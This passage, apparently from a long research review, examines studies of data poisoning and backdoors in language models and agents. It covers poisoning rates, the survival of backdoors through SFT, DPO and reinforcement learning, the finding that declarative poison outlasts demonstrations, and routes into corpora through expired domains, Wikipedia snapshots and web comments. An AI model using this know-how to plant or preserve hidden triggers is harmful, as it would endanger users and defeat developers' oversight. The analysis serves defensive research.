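| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens out of 100 billion | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
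| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every size |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clearly effective and persistent |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Below the lowest rate reported as persistent |

The poisoning rate in the main experiments was 0.1%. Reducing it to 0.01% made almost no difference, and even 0.001% produced a lasting backdoor, so this attack needed far less poison than the main experiments used.

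Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a pre-training corpus. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text that Wikipedia contributes to training corpora. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of OLMo's corpus, so on this estimate an attacker could control up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. That is 270 times the lowest rate at which gibberish persisted. The actual share depends on how heavily a developer weights Wikipedia and whether anyone notices the changes, but it could be much smaller than 0.27% and still exceed that lowest rate.

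The failure at 0.0001% is harder to interpret because the reported tests come after alignment. A weak result could mean that pre-training never implanted the backdoor or that clean training removed a faint one. The series also can't show whether the share of poison or the absolute amount matters, since every corpus had the same number of tokens and the two changed together.

### The jailbreak backdoor

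The jailbreak test used JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, with the trigger added to each one. Llama-Guard-2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, both after SFT and after DPO.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues took this as a success for alignment and wrote that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor". They withdrew that explanation in the ICLR version, writing that the attack's failure is "not due to the success of SFT and DPO in removing the backdoor". With 0.1% poisoning, the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so the backdoor had never worked properly and there was little for alignment to remove.

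Two later publications describe this result inaccurately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, says the jailbreak attacks persisted less strongly than the others, which suggests a working backdoor that faded. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted in fine-tuning, lists jailbreaking among the effects that can survive SFT and DPO.

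The evidence for the revised explanation is limited. The paper prints one reply from the poisoned 7B model before post-training, to a request about smuggling drugs through airport security. The model first says it doesn't know a great way to do it, then offers some help anyway and drifts into nonsense about filters and home tests. One would expect this from a model that has half learned to comply, but it is a single sample. The team says the models failed before safety training, based on having examined them. Readers can't check this because the team did not report a success rate for the backdoor at this stage.

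The final test has a related weakness, because it counts a reply as unsafe only if the classifier recognises it as such, and a garbled attempt to help may well pass as safe. The unsafe rate is $u = a\times c$, where $a$ is the share of harmful requests that the model tries to comply with and $c$ is the share of those replies that are coherent enough for the classifier to flag. In an invented example, an unpoisoned model with $a=10\%$ and $c=90\%$ and a poisoned one with $a=90\%$ and $c=10\%$ both have an unsafe rate of 9%, even though the poisoned model tries to comply nine times as often. An attacker would gain nothing from that poisoned model, but a more capable model with the same tendency would be dangerous.

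The replies after SFT and DPO suggest that something like this may be happening. Zhang and colleagues found that when the trigger was present, the poisoned models behaved very differently from the unpoisoned ones and often produced incoherent text. In one example, both kinds of model respond to a request, with the trigger added, for help getting a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally. The unpoisoned model disclaims expertise and refers the user to a professional. The poisoned model claims that supplying fake doctors' orders would be legal, then produces fragments about army medicine and deceiving people. In another example, the poisoned 7B model responds to a request for a hateful speech by announcing a proposal on the subject and repeating one meaningless phrase.

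The trigger still affected the poisoned models more than the clean ones, so alignment had not completely erased what the poison taught. The attack arguably persisted by the team's own broad definition, although they illustrate the breakdown with examples and don't measure how often it happens. The perplexity test might have missed the breakdown anyway. Repetition is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can score as more fluent than one writing normal prose.

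But the trigger might simply push the model back towards the kind of text it saw in the poison, which it never learned to write well. In that case, what survived would not be a hidden willingness to help with crimes. A general lack of fluency doesn't fully explain the breakdown, because an unpoisoned model of the same size can produce a passable refusal. The ICLR version proposes that the poison contained too little conversation for a model to learn to chat from, and that jailbreaking takes more examples to learn than the other behaviours. A hundred million tokens is a lot of conversation in absolute terms, but it was scattered through a corpus a thousand times larger, and the models were still learning to write at all.

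The poison and the clean safety data both drew on HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't make clear whether the poison's harmful replies came from the rejected side of the same pairs. If they did, DPO would have trained directly against some of the text that the poison taught, which is about as favourable to the developer as an experiment can be. A jailbreak backdoor that survived this would have been strong evidence of persistence, but its disappearance would tell us much less about a real attack. The overlap affects the final test less, since JailbreakBench has its own requests.

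Three accounts of the result are worth comparing.

| Account | No rise in unsafe replies after alignment | Trigger still breaks up the text | Poor compliance before safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment erased a working backdoor | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| The model never learned to comply coherently | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Alignment damaged a working backdoor without erasing it | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |

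All three accounts predict the safety scores, so the scores can't help us choose between them. The breakdown of triggered text counts against complete erasure, and the team's observations before safety training count against the two accounts that assume the backdoor worked at that point. The second account fits best, but it would be better supported if the third column included a measured rate as well as a sample and the researchers' description.

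The revision also removes an apparent conflict with other work. Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors from their "sleeper agents", models that learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, and the preprint contrasts its own result with theirs. If the preprint's jailbreak never worked, the two results do not conflict, because only the sleeper agents had a working backdoor to remove. Sanderson and colleagues planted a working jailbreak backdoor during SFT and found that clean DPO on HH-RLHF deactivated it. Preference optimisation can thus have a large effect on a jailbreak backdoor, though theirs did not come from pre-training.

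### The argument for removal after the experiment

The argument for removal covered both gibberish and jailbreaking. The prediction about gibberish failed, because gibberish survived alignment. The prediction about jailbreaking was not properly tested. Jailbreaking did not appear, and the preprint's wording supports the reading that alignment removed it, but the ICLR version does not.

The models were post-trained on only two public datasets, much less than Olmo 3 received, and longer training might weaken a backdoor. One could therefore object that they were not well aligned. But on prompts without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish were as fluent as the clean ones, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could not have told from these tests that the alignment was inadequate.

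The failure with gibberish doesn't settle the jailbreak question either, because clean safety data has far more in common with a jailbreak than with random characters. A proper test would need a model capable enough to comply coherently when the trigger appears. Researchers would measure the attack's success rate before training the model to refuse, then again after SFT and after DPO. They would use safety data from a different source than the poison and check the replies for coherence as well as harm.

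## Do implanted behaviours survive in models trained to act as agents?

The jailbreak test could not show how clean training affects a working backdoor, because the models may never have learned one. Hu and colleagues chose a behaviour that a small model can perform, running a command chosen by the attacker, and measured it after every stage of training. In their most successful attack, the model ran the command slightly more often after clean DPO and reinforcement learning than it had after SFT. When they wrote the poison differently, the model hardly ever ran the command after the same training.

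### How the agents were built and tested

The team trained models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, and poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments. The largest model had about 25 training tokens per parameter, compared with 14 for Zhang and colleagues' largest model. The team repeated each main experiment with three random seeds, which set the random choices in training, to show how much the results vary by chance.

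Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent for the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing commands. SFT used 135,274 examples, half of them command-line work and half general material, plus 15,096 safe replies from HH-RLHF. DPO used 9,369 safety pairs from the same dataset. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with GRPO, which compares the model's attempts at each task with one another.

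These models are agents only in a limited sense, since they read one request and write one reply containing a command. After all this training, the 4B model got the first word of the command right on 67.2% of ordinary test tasks and matched the whole reference command on 11.5%. An unpoisoned model scored 64.6% and 11.9%, so a developer comparing these scores would see nothing wrong.

The team tried two triggers, one rare and one ordinary. An attacker has to put the rare trigger where the agent will read it, and in the main test the team put it in a short message attached to an unrelated task. The ordinary trigger is a family of file paths that users might include in their own requests. The team tested it with paths that appear in none of the poisoned documents.

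A reply counts as a success for the attacker if it contains the command. The test does not run the command, but a second language model checked a sample and judged that the command would work as written in 98.5% of the sampled replies to the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those to the rare one.

### The success rate through the stages

The table gives results for the 4B model with the more effective kind of poison. Each figure is the share of triggered prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The figures are averages over three runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

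| Last stage completed | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) |
| SFT | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) |
| DPO | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

The backdoor appears during SFT. Before SFT, the models also score about zero on ordinary command-line tasks, because they have not learned the chat template or how to answer requests with commands. The command a model writes after SFT still depends on what it learned in pre-training, including, for triggered requests, what it learned from the poisoned data. The argument for removal relied on good behaviour spreading from clean prompts to triggered ones. Here, the habit of answering with a command also spread to triggered prompts, which helped the attacker.

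One run directly supports this explanation. With the ordinary trigger, one of the three 4B models already produced the command on 85% of prompts before any post-training, while the other two did so on fewer than 5%.

SFT could have weakened the backdoor and still raised the score by making what remained visible. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report results that make this plausible in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in finished coding models and then applied clean SFT. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. These models could already write commands, so they had no new format to learn before they could show the behaviour, and any weakening was visible at once.

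DPO changed almost nothing, which is unsurprising given its training data. The preference pairs train a model to choose between conversational replies to harmful or sensitive requests, whereas the test prompts are requests for help with routine computer work and the bad reply is a command. In terms of the one-step formula for DPO, the parameter changes that favour a safer conversational reply probably have little in common with those that would make this command less likely. DPO also ran for only about 220 updates, compared with roughly 11,000 for SFT, and its learning rate was 40 times lower.

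This measurement is still more informative than the gibberish result, where the success rate was near 100% and could have barely moved even if the odds had changed a lot. In single attempts with the ordinary trigger, the 4B models produced the command 48.7% of the time after SFT and 48.3% after DPO. If every prompt had the same rate, halving the odds would have lowered it to about 32%. Prompts differ, so the fall would be somewhat smaller, but it should still be easy to see. This DPO therefore had very little effect on the backdoor. Preference pairs that rejected dangerous commands might have had more, but Hu and colleagues did not try them.

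Reinforcement learning made the models much better at ordinary tasks without removing the backdoor. The attack's success rate with the rare trigger fell from 13.8% to 10.5%, and its success rate with the ordinary trigger rose slightly. Both changes are small compared with the differences between runs. None of the training tasks was designed to contain the trigger, so training did not penalise the models for producing the attacker's command.

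Other experiments had the same result, although their backdoors did not come from pre-training. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning after SFT left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning improved an agent's success at its intended tasks without removing a backdoor.

### What the controls establish

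Unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. This was almost guaranteed, because the exact command comes from the poisoned documents and a clean model would have to invent it. So even if a poisoned model produces the command only a few times, the poison must be the cause.

In the more demanding control, poisoned models get the same tasks without the trigger. When the team removed the rare trigger or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of replies, so the rare trigger does control the behaviour.

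The evidence is weaker for the ordinary trigger. The poisoned models did not show the implanted behaviour on a general set of command-line tasks. But the ordinary-trigger requests ask the agent to set something up on a computer, and Hu and colleagues report no test that keeps those requests and changes only the file path. Without that test, we cannot tell how much the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request.

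Some of the difference between the triggers (92.7% and 10.5%) may come from the tasks. For the rare trigger, the team used tasks such as searching files and checking logs, and deliberately left out requests to download or install software. The attacker's command is a more natural reply to those requests than to a question about logs.

### One attempt or thirty-two

A user who meets the trigger once faces a lower risk than the headline figures suggest. These are the results after reinforcement learning, again with the more effective kind of poison:

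| Trigger and model | Single attempt | At least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare, in an attached message, 0.6B | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare, in an attached message, 1.7B | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare, in an attached message, 4B | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare, at a random place in the task, 4B | 2.7% | 12.5% |

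Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model produces the command in one attempt at prompt $i$, and let $N$ be the number of prompts. The two expected rates are

$$A_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{32}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\right]$$

The successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. The command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 12.5% of prompts (last row). If every prompt had the same 2.7% chance per attempt, that figure would be about 58%. On the prompts where the command appeared at all, it appeared in about 22% of attempts.

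The 32-attempt measure allows for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it repeats the same task, whereas the agent's users would bring different ones. If a model's single-attempt rate is 2.7%, an attacker who reaches it through 32 randomly drawn tasks has about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. The 32-attempt figure therefore overestimates the risk to one user on one occasion and underestimates the attacker's chance over 32 separate tasks. The single-attempt rate is the better starting point for estimating both.

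### Larger models and smaller doses

The table also shows that the attack grew stronger with model size. With the ordinary trigger, all three 4B runs scored higher than the highest 1.7B run. The trend is less clear between the two smaller sizes, because the 1.7B runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% and the lowest scored below the highest 0.6B run. With the rare trigger, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4B are limited evidence for that prediction. The experiment also lacked the stage of training on high-quality text that many commercial recipes include between pre-training and post-training.

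The team lowered the poison dose for the 4B model with the rare trigger to find out how little is enough. Each row below shows a single run, scored over 32 attempts.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Full set | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

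The last figure means that 2,500 documents produced a backdoor that worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts. In single attempts the rate was 0.07%, about 22 replies out of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no such replies, so the effect is real but tiny. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% as the dose fell is probably noise, as the authors say. The top row is the strongest of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%, so the table exaggerates how steeply the effect falls with the dose.

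In further single runs, the command never appeared with 250 documents, at any model size or with either trigger tested. With 2,500 documents and the ordinary trigger, the 0.6B and 1.7B models also ended at zero. Smaller models were trained on less text in these runs, so the results are hard to compare with those of the main experiments.

One result is hard to fit into a simple trend. A 1.7B model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare trigger, whereas the 4B model reached 0.8% with the same number in 100 billion. The 1.7B models in the main experiments averaged only 4.0%, although their poisoning rate was four times as high. The amount of clean text may matter, or the result may be due to chance. One run at each dose is too few to locate a threshold or to decide whether a fixed number of documents is enough at every scale.

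### Showing a behaviour and stating it as a fact

All the results so far come from poisoned documents that describe the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as though it were a fact about how a system works. Hu and colleagues call this declaration. They also tested demonstration, in which the poisoned documents are example conversations where an assistant sees the trigger and replies with the command. Zhang and colleagues had used demonstration for their backdoors.

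Demonstration was a far worse preparation for an agent than declaration, even though it shows the very behaviour that the attacker wants. With the ordinary trigger at 4B, demonstration ended at 3.2% over 32 attempts and declaration at 92.7%. The single-attempt rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare trigger, demonstration ended at 0.0% and declaration at 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that demonstration teaches a response pattern, which clean post-training may overwrite with better responses to similar requests. They suggest that declaration instead teaches something more like a belief about what a situation requires, which clean examples of tool use may leave uncorrected.

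The results fit this hypothesis, but they also fit at least two others. The models may never have learned much from the demonstrations, in which case clean training had little to overwrite. Scores after pre-training were close to zero, but those tests used a chat template unfamiliar to the models, so we can't tell from them how much the models had learned. The models may instead have learned the behaviour but tied it to the chat templates in the poisoned documents, all of which differed from the one used in the finished agent. The backdoor would then be intact, but the test would not trigger it.

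An experiment could separate these explanations by putting triggered requests into one of the poison's templates and testing the models before and after SFT. If SFT overwrote the behaviour, the command should appear before SFT and disappear afterwards. If the models never learned to produce the command, it should be missing both times, and if they learned to produce it only in the poison's templates, it should appear both times. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test.

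The declarations also came in a wider range of document styles than the poison that showed the rule. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that variety among documents strongly affects how widely a model applies what it learns from them, so this difference may account for some of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues taught models by demonstration to produce gibberish, and after clean SFT and DPO the models still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that clean training overwrites response patterns in general. Clean training may still overwrite them when the clean data covers similar situations. Hu and colleagues gave their models tens of thousands of examples of good commands, while ordinary preference data contains very little about random characters.

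### Do models treat planted claims as beliefs?

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, loosely define a model's belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of ...". They had a language model write documents that treat a false claim as true, then trained a finished chat model on them as if they were more pre-training text. In most experiments, the chat model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on 40,000 documents. Hu and colleagues modelled declaration on this method.

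The team tested each claim in four ways. Two were multiple-choice tests, one of which offered the true and false versions as rival answers. In the third, the model answered open questions on the topic. In the last, it read full descriptions of both versions and reasoned about which was more likely. The models adopted all but the most implausible claims, but the tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, then identified the inverse square law as correct when given descriptions of both.

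A model can therefore act on a claim that it would reject under direct comparison. Similarly, a backdoored agent might produce the attacker's command but, if asked, explain why nobody should run it. Hu and colleagues scored only the commands and did not question the models about the rule. By Wang and colleagues' definition, Hu and colleagues have shown one consistent behaviour in one kind of context.

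Slocum and colleagues tested for effects further from the planted claim, and their work is more relevant to agents. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In one case, they trained the model on documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven. The models generally used the planted facts in tasks like this, except for the most blatant falsehoods. They also defended the facts when told that their training had included something false, and over several rounds of debate with another model. They abandoned claims that contradicted basic knowledge more easily.

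This supports the first half of the hypothesis. Documents that only state a claim can change what a model does in a task that looks nothing like those documents. A model may learn an attacker's rule about an otherwise meaningless string especially easily, because nothing else it has learned contradicts the rule.

The evidence for the second half, that clean training leaves such beliefs uncorrected, is much weaker. Slocum and colleagues challenged the planted facts through prompts, which do not change the model's parameters as SFT and DPO do. Beliefs that resist argument might also resist further training, but the experiments do not show this. Both teams also planted their claims after post-training, whereas poison in a pre-training corpus comes before it and makes up a tiny part of the text.

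*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models trained on reward hacking, which means earning marks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It finds that planting a belief through documents before this training does not prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in a narrow task spreads to others. The reward-hacking training was not clean and had a different purpose, so the result does not refute Hu and colleagues, but it suggests that a belief that shows up in tests may still have little influence on what a model learns next.

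In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied how false claims compete with true ones. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on documents about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the documents gave a false answer, the models gave false answers 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the documents gave a false answer, and to above 55% when at least 90% did. The models' preferences often changed suddenly after staying the same for a long time.

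These percentages are shares of the documents on a particular topic, so they are not comparable with a poisoning rate of 0.1% of the whole corpus. But they suggest why a small amount of poison in a huge corpus might be enough. If nobody else writes about a trigger, the attacker's documents can be 0.1% of the corpus and 100% of the documents that mention that trigger. Correct documents contradict a false claim about cheetahs, but nothing in pre-training or clean post-training contradicts the invented rule. This gives some support to the idea that clean training fails to correct the rule, whether or not we call the rule a belief.

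Churina and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the false answers arise. They replaced a poisoned model's internal activity at one layer with activity from a clean model and checked whether the right answer returned. It returned in up to 56.8% of cases, mostly when they changed later layers. Stronger false preferences were harder to reverse. Because the replacement activity came from a clean model, this shows where an outside correction works but does not establish that the poisoned model still stores the right answer.

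The paper is a limited test of the belief hypothesis, mainly because it measures models after continued pre-training, without any SFT or DPO afterwards. The poisoned models also became much worse at a common-sense benchmark, and with longer training their explanations broke down into repetition, so some false answers may reflect general damage. Testing the hypothesis most requires measuring whether clean data can reverse the changes. A 2025 workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* listed this as something to measure and described work on reversing the changes as still under way.

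In Churina and colleagues' experiments, the models' answers to factual questions changed while their scores on two alignment benchmarks stayed largely stable, so a developer watching only those benchmarks would have missed the change. Testing an agent against only one kind of poison can be similarly misleading. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a 4B agent poisoned by demonstration produced the attacker's command in about one in a thousand triggered attempts after clean post-training. With declaration, the same trigger and clean training gave about one in two. If they had tested only demonstration, clean post-training would have looked like a good defence. An attacker can use a kind of poison the developer hasn't tested, but checking an agent's commands before they run doesn't require the developer to guess which kind that will be.

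## How much poison is needed, and does clean training wear it away?

Training on more text makes poisoning harder if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the corpus, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. At a rate of 0.1%, poisoning the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 would take almost six billion tokens of poison. Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number is enough in what they describe as the largest pre-training poisoning experiments up to October 2025. They found that 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. They measured this before any post-training, so a backdoor that survives SFT and DPO could need more documents.

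### A fixed number of documents

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text, giving eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained every case with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

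The team had each model continue ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The team tested no amounts in between, so the threshold could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250 documents.

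A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of each corpus gives the poisoning rate:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
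| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1 billion tokens |

The poisoning rate for the largest model is about 22 times lower than for the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well. The last column shows that the 13B model trained on roughly a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents but still learned the backdoor.

Model size and corpus size rise together in the table, so a larger model might learn more from each example and offset the dilution from more clean text. The extra runs at 600M and 2B vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The amount made little difference, but these runs cover only a fourfold range. The Olmo 3 corpus is about 23 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of it. The number of poisoned documents needed may well stay constant at that scale, but these experiments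 don't show that it does.

The team varied the clean data more widely in fine-tuning. They planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $b$ is the number of poisoned ones. Under the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one summarises their data and is not a law. *Winter Soldier* reports a similar pattern in pre-training, where a "critical mass" of poison matters more than its share of the corpus.

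The figure of 250 documents applies to one behaviour and one way of training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents poisoned with 250 documents never produced the attacker's command. The number needed also depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

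How the poison is spread through training also has some effect. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and when the team packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, scattering a few documents across a huge corpus would be efficient, and an attacker with no control over the order of training would get that arrangement anyway.

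### The dose that installs and the dose that survives

Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether their backdoors would persist through realistic post-training, so their result does not show that the effects of 250 poisoned documents survive SFT and DPO. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish output persisted through both at a poisoning rate of only 0.001%, but Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive.

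In Zhang and colleagues' corpus, 0.001% was a million tokens, and the lower dose, which they did not report as persistent, was 100,000. At 1,680 tokens per document, 100,000 tokens would be about 60 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models. So the weakest attack probably failed during pre-training, and clean post-training may have had nothing to remove. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their poison in different formats. It also does not show what would happen to a backdoor installed with 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two doses.

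How well a backdoor works when pre-training ends seems to be a poor guide to how well it survives clean training. Souly and colleagues planted several backdoors in Pythia, a family of open models. All of them worked almost every time, but they faded at different speeds when training continued on clean data.

### Four tests of clean training

The team tried clean training on backdoors of different kinds:

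| Model | Implanted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, poisoned in pre-training | Switching to German | At least 1,700 more steps of pre-training | Fell slowly |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned in fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless instructions and replies | Near zero |
| Pythia 6.9B, poisoned in pre-training | Switching to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Almost zero |
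| GPT-3.5-turbo, poisoned in fine-tuning | Switching to German | 100 or more German questions with English answers | Below 30% |

None of these tests used DPO or any other form of preference optimisation.

Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pre-training from a published copy of the model made halfway through, added poison for a while and then returned to clean text. After 1,700 steps of clean training, or about 3.6 billion tokens, the backdoor was weaker but not gone. The team compared three ways of mixing in the poison. One of the resulting backdoors faded faster than another at first but was stronger later, and they declined to draw a rule from three cases.

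In a separate run, they poisoned Pythia just before the end of its pre-training and let it finish on clean text, which took about 1,000 steps. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training:

$$\text{ASR}(t)\approx a-c\log t$$

where $t$ is the number of clean steps and $a$ and $c$ are constants. On this curve, every tenfold increase in clean training removes the same number of percentage points. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate drops from 90% to 80% between step 100 and step 1,000. The next ten points would then take until step 10,000. Clean text does wear the backdoor away, but each further point costs more training than the last. The curve can't continue indefinitely, since a rate cannot fall below zero, and 1,000 steps are too few to show where it would end.

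Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected most of those mistakes, while the real trigger lost its effect slowly. A developer would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident, even though it was weaker.

The Llama result is more encouraging for developers. The team first fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't, then trained it at length on harmless instruction data. By the end, the model hardly ever complied with triggered requests, however many poisoned examples it had trained on. The instruction data contained no harmful requests, so it could not have taught the model to refuse them. A better explanation is that the model forgot the poisoned training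 and went back to refusing, as Meta had already trained it to do. A base model poisoned in pre-training has no earlier safety training to return to.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. In a related check, the team fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 clean examples. Its accuracy on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of an option, as the test requires. If removing an unknown backdoor depends on forgetting, a developer needs training that degrades the backdoor faster than the rest of the model.

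### Simulated alignment

In the last two rows of the table, a small amount of clean data had a large effect. The team called training on this data "simulated alignment". German answers stood in for harmful ones, so the team simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer in English even when the user wrote in German.

For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions. Billions of tokens of general web text had lowered the rate only slowly. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of training used different settings, but it suggests that the content of the clean data matters far more than its quantity. The one-step formula for DPO, which has a counterpart for SFT, gives a reason. Training a model to write English where it would otherwise write German changes the parameters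 in a direction that probably also makes German less likely after the trigger, while a random web page has no particular connection with that choice.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably, but not to eliminate it. That backdoor was added by fine-tuning through OpenAI's commercial service. The team thinks the service probably changes only a small set of weights, which might make its effects easier to undo.

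The examples worked without the trigger, but the team could choose them only because they knew what the backdoor did. A developer unaware of the poison would have no reason to train a model to answer German speakers in English, which would make it worse for those users. So for most implanted behaviours, this is a method for removing a backdoor that someone has already found.

Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because ordinary safety training already teaches the opposite behaviour, refusal. The simulation therefore gives some reason to expect safety training to weaken a jailbreak backdoor, though choosing between two languages may be simpler than choosing between refusing and helping. Teaching the opposite behaviour is not always enough, since training on fluent replies did not remove the gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models.

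### How poison gets into a corpus

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get it there. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. If a listed site's domain name has expired, an outsider can buy it and change what those users download. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They looked for signs that anyone had done this to two such datasets and found none.

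Wikipedia poses a different problem, which matters more for text. Its editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but training corpora use periodic snapshots of the site. If a snapshot copies a page before editors correct it, the false text stays in the snapshot and in the training data of everyone who uses it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that doesn't depend on one famous site, the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora, would end up in the training data. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

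$$P(\text{included})=0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

The researchers multiplied three factors: the share of 181,857 sampled pages on which they detected comments, the share of comments that remained when software extracted the page's text, and the chance that the page then passed the filters used for the Olmo 3 corpus. The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. They estimate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

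The researchers' estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. For ethical reasons, they did not post on real websites, so the estimate leaves out moderators and spam protection. Their survey also found that at most 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account.

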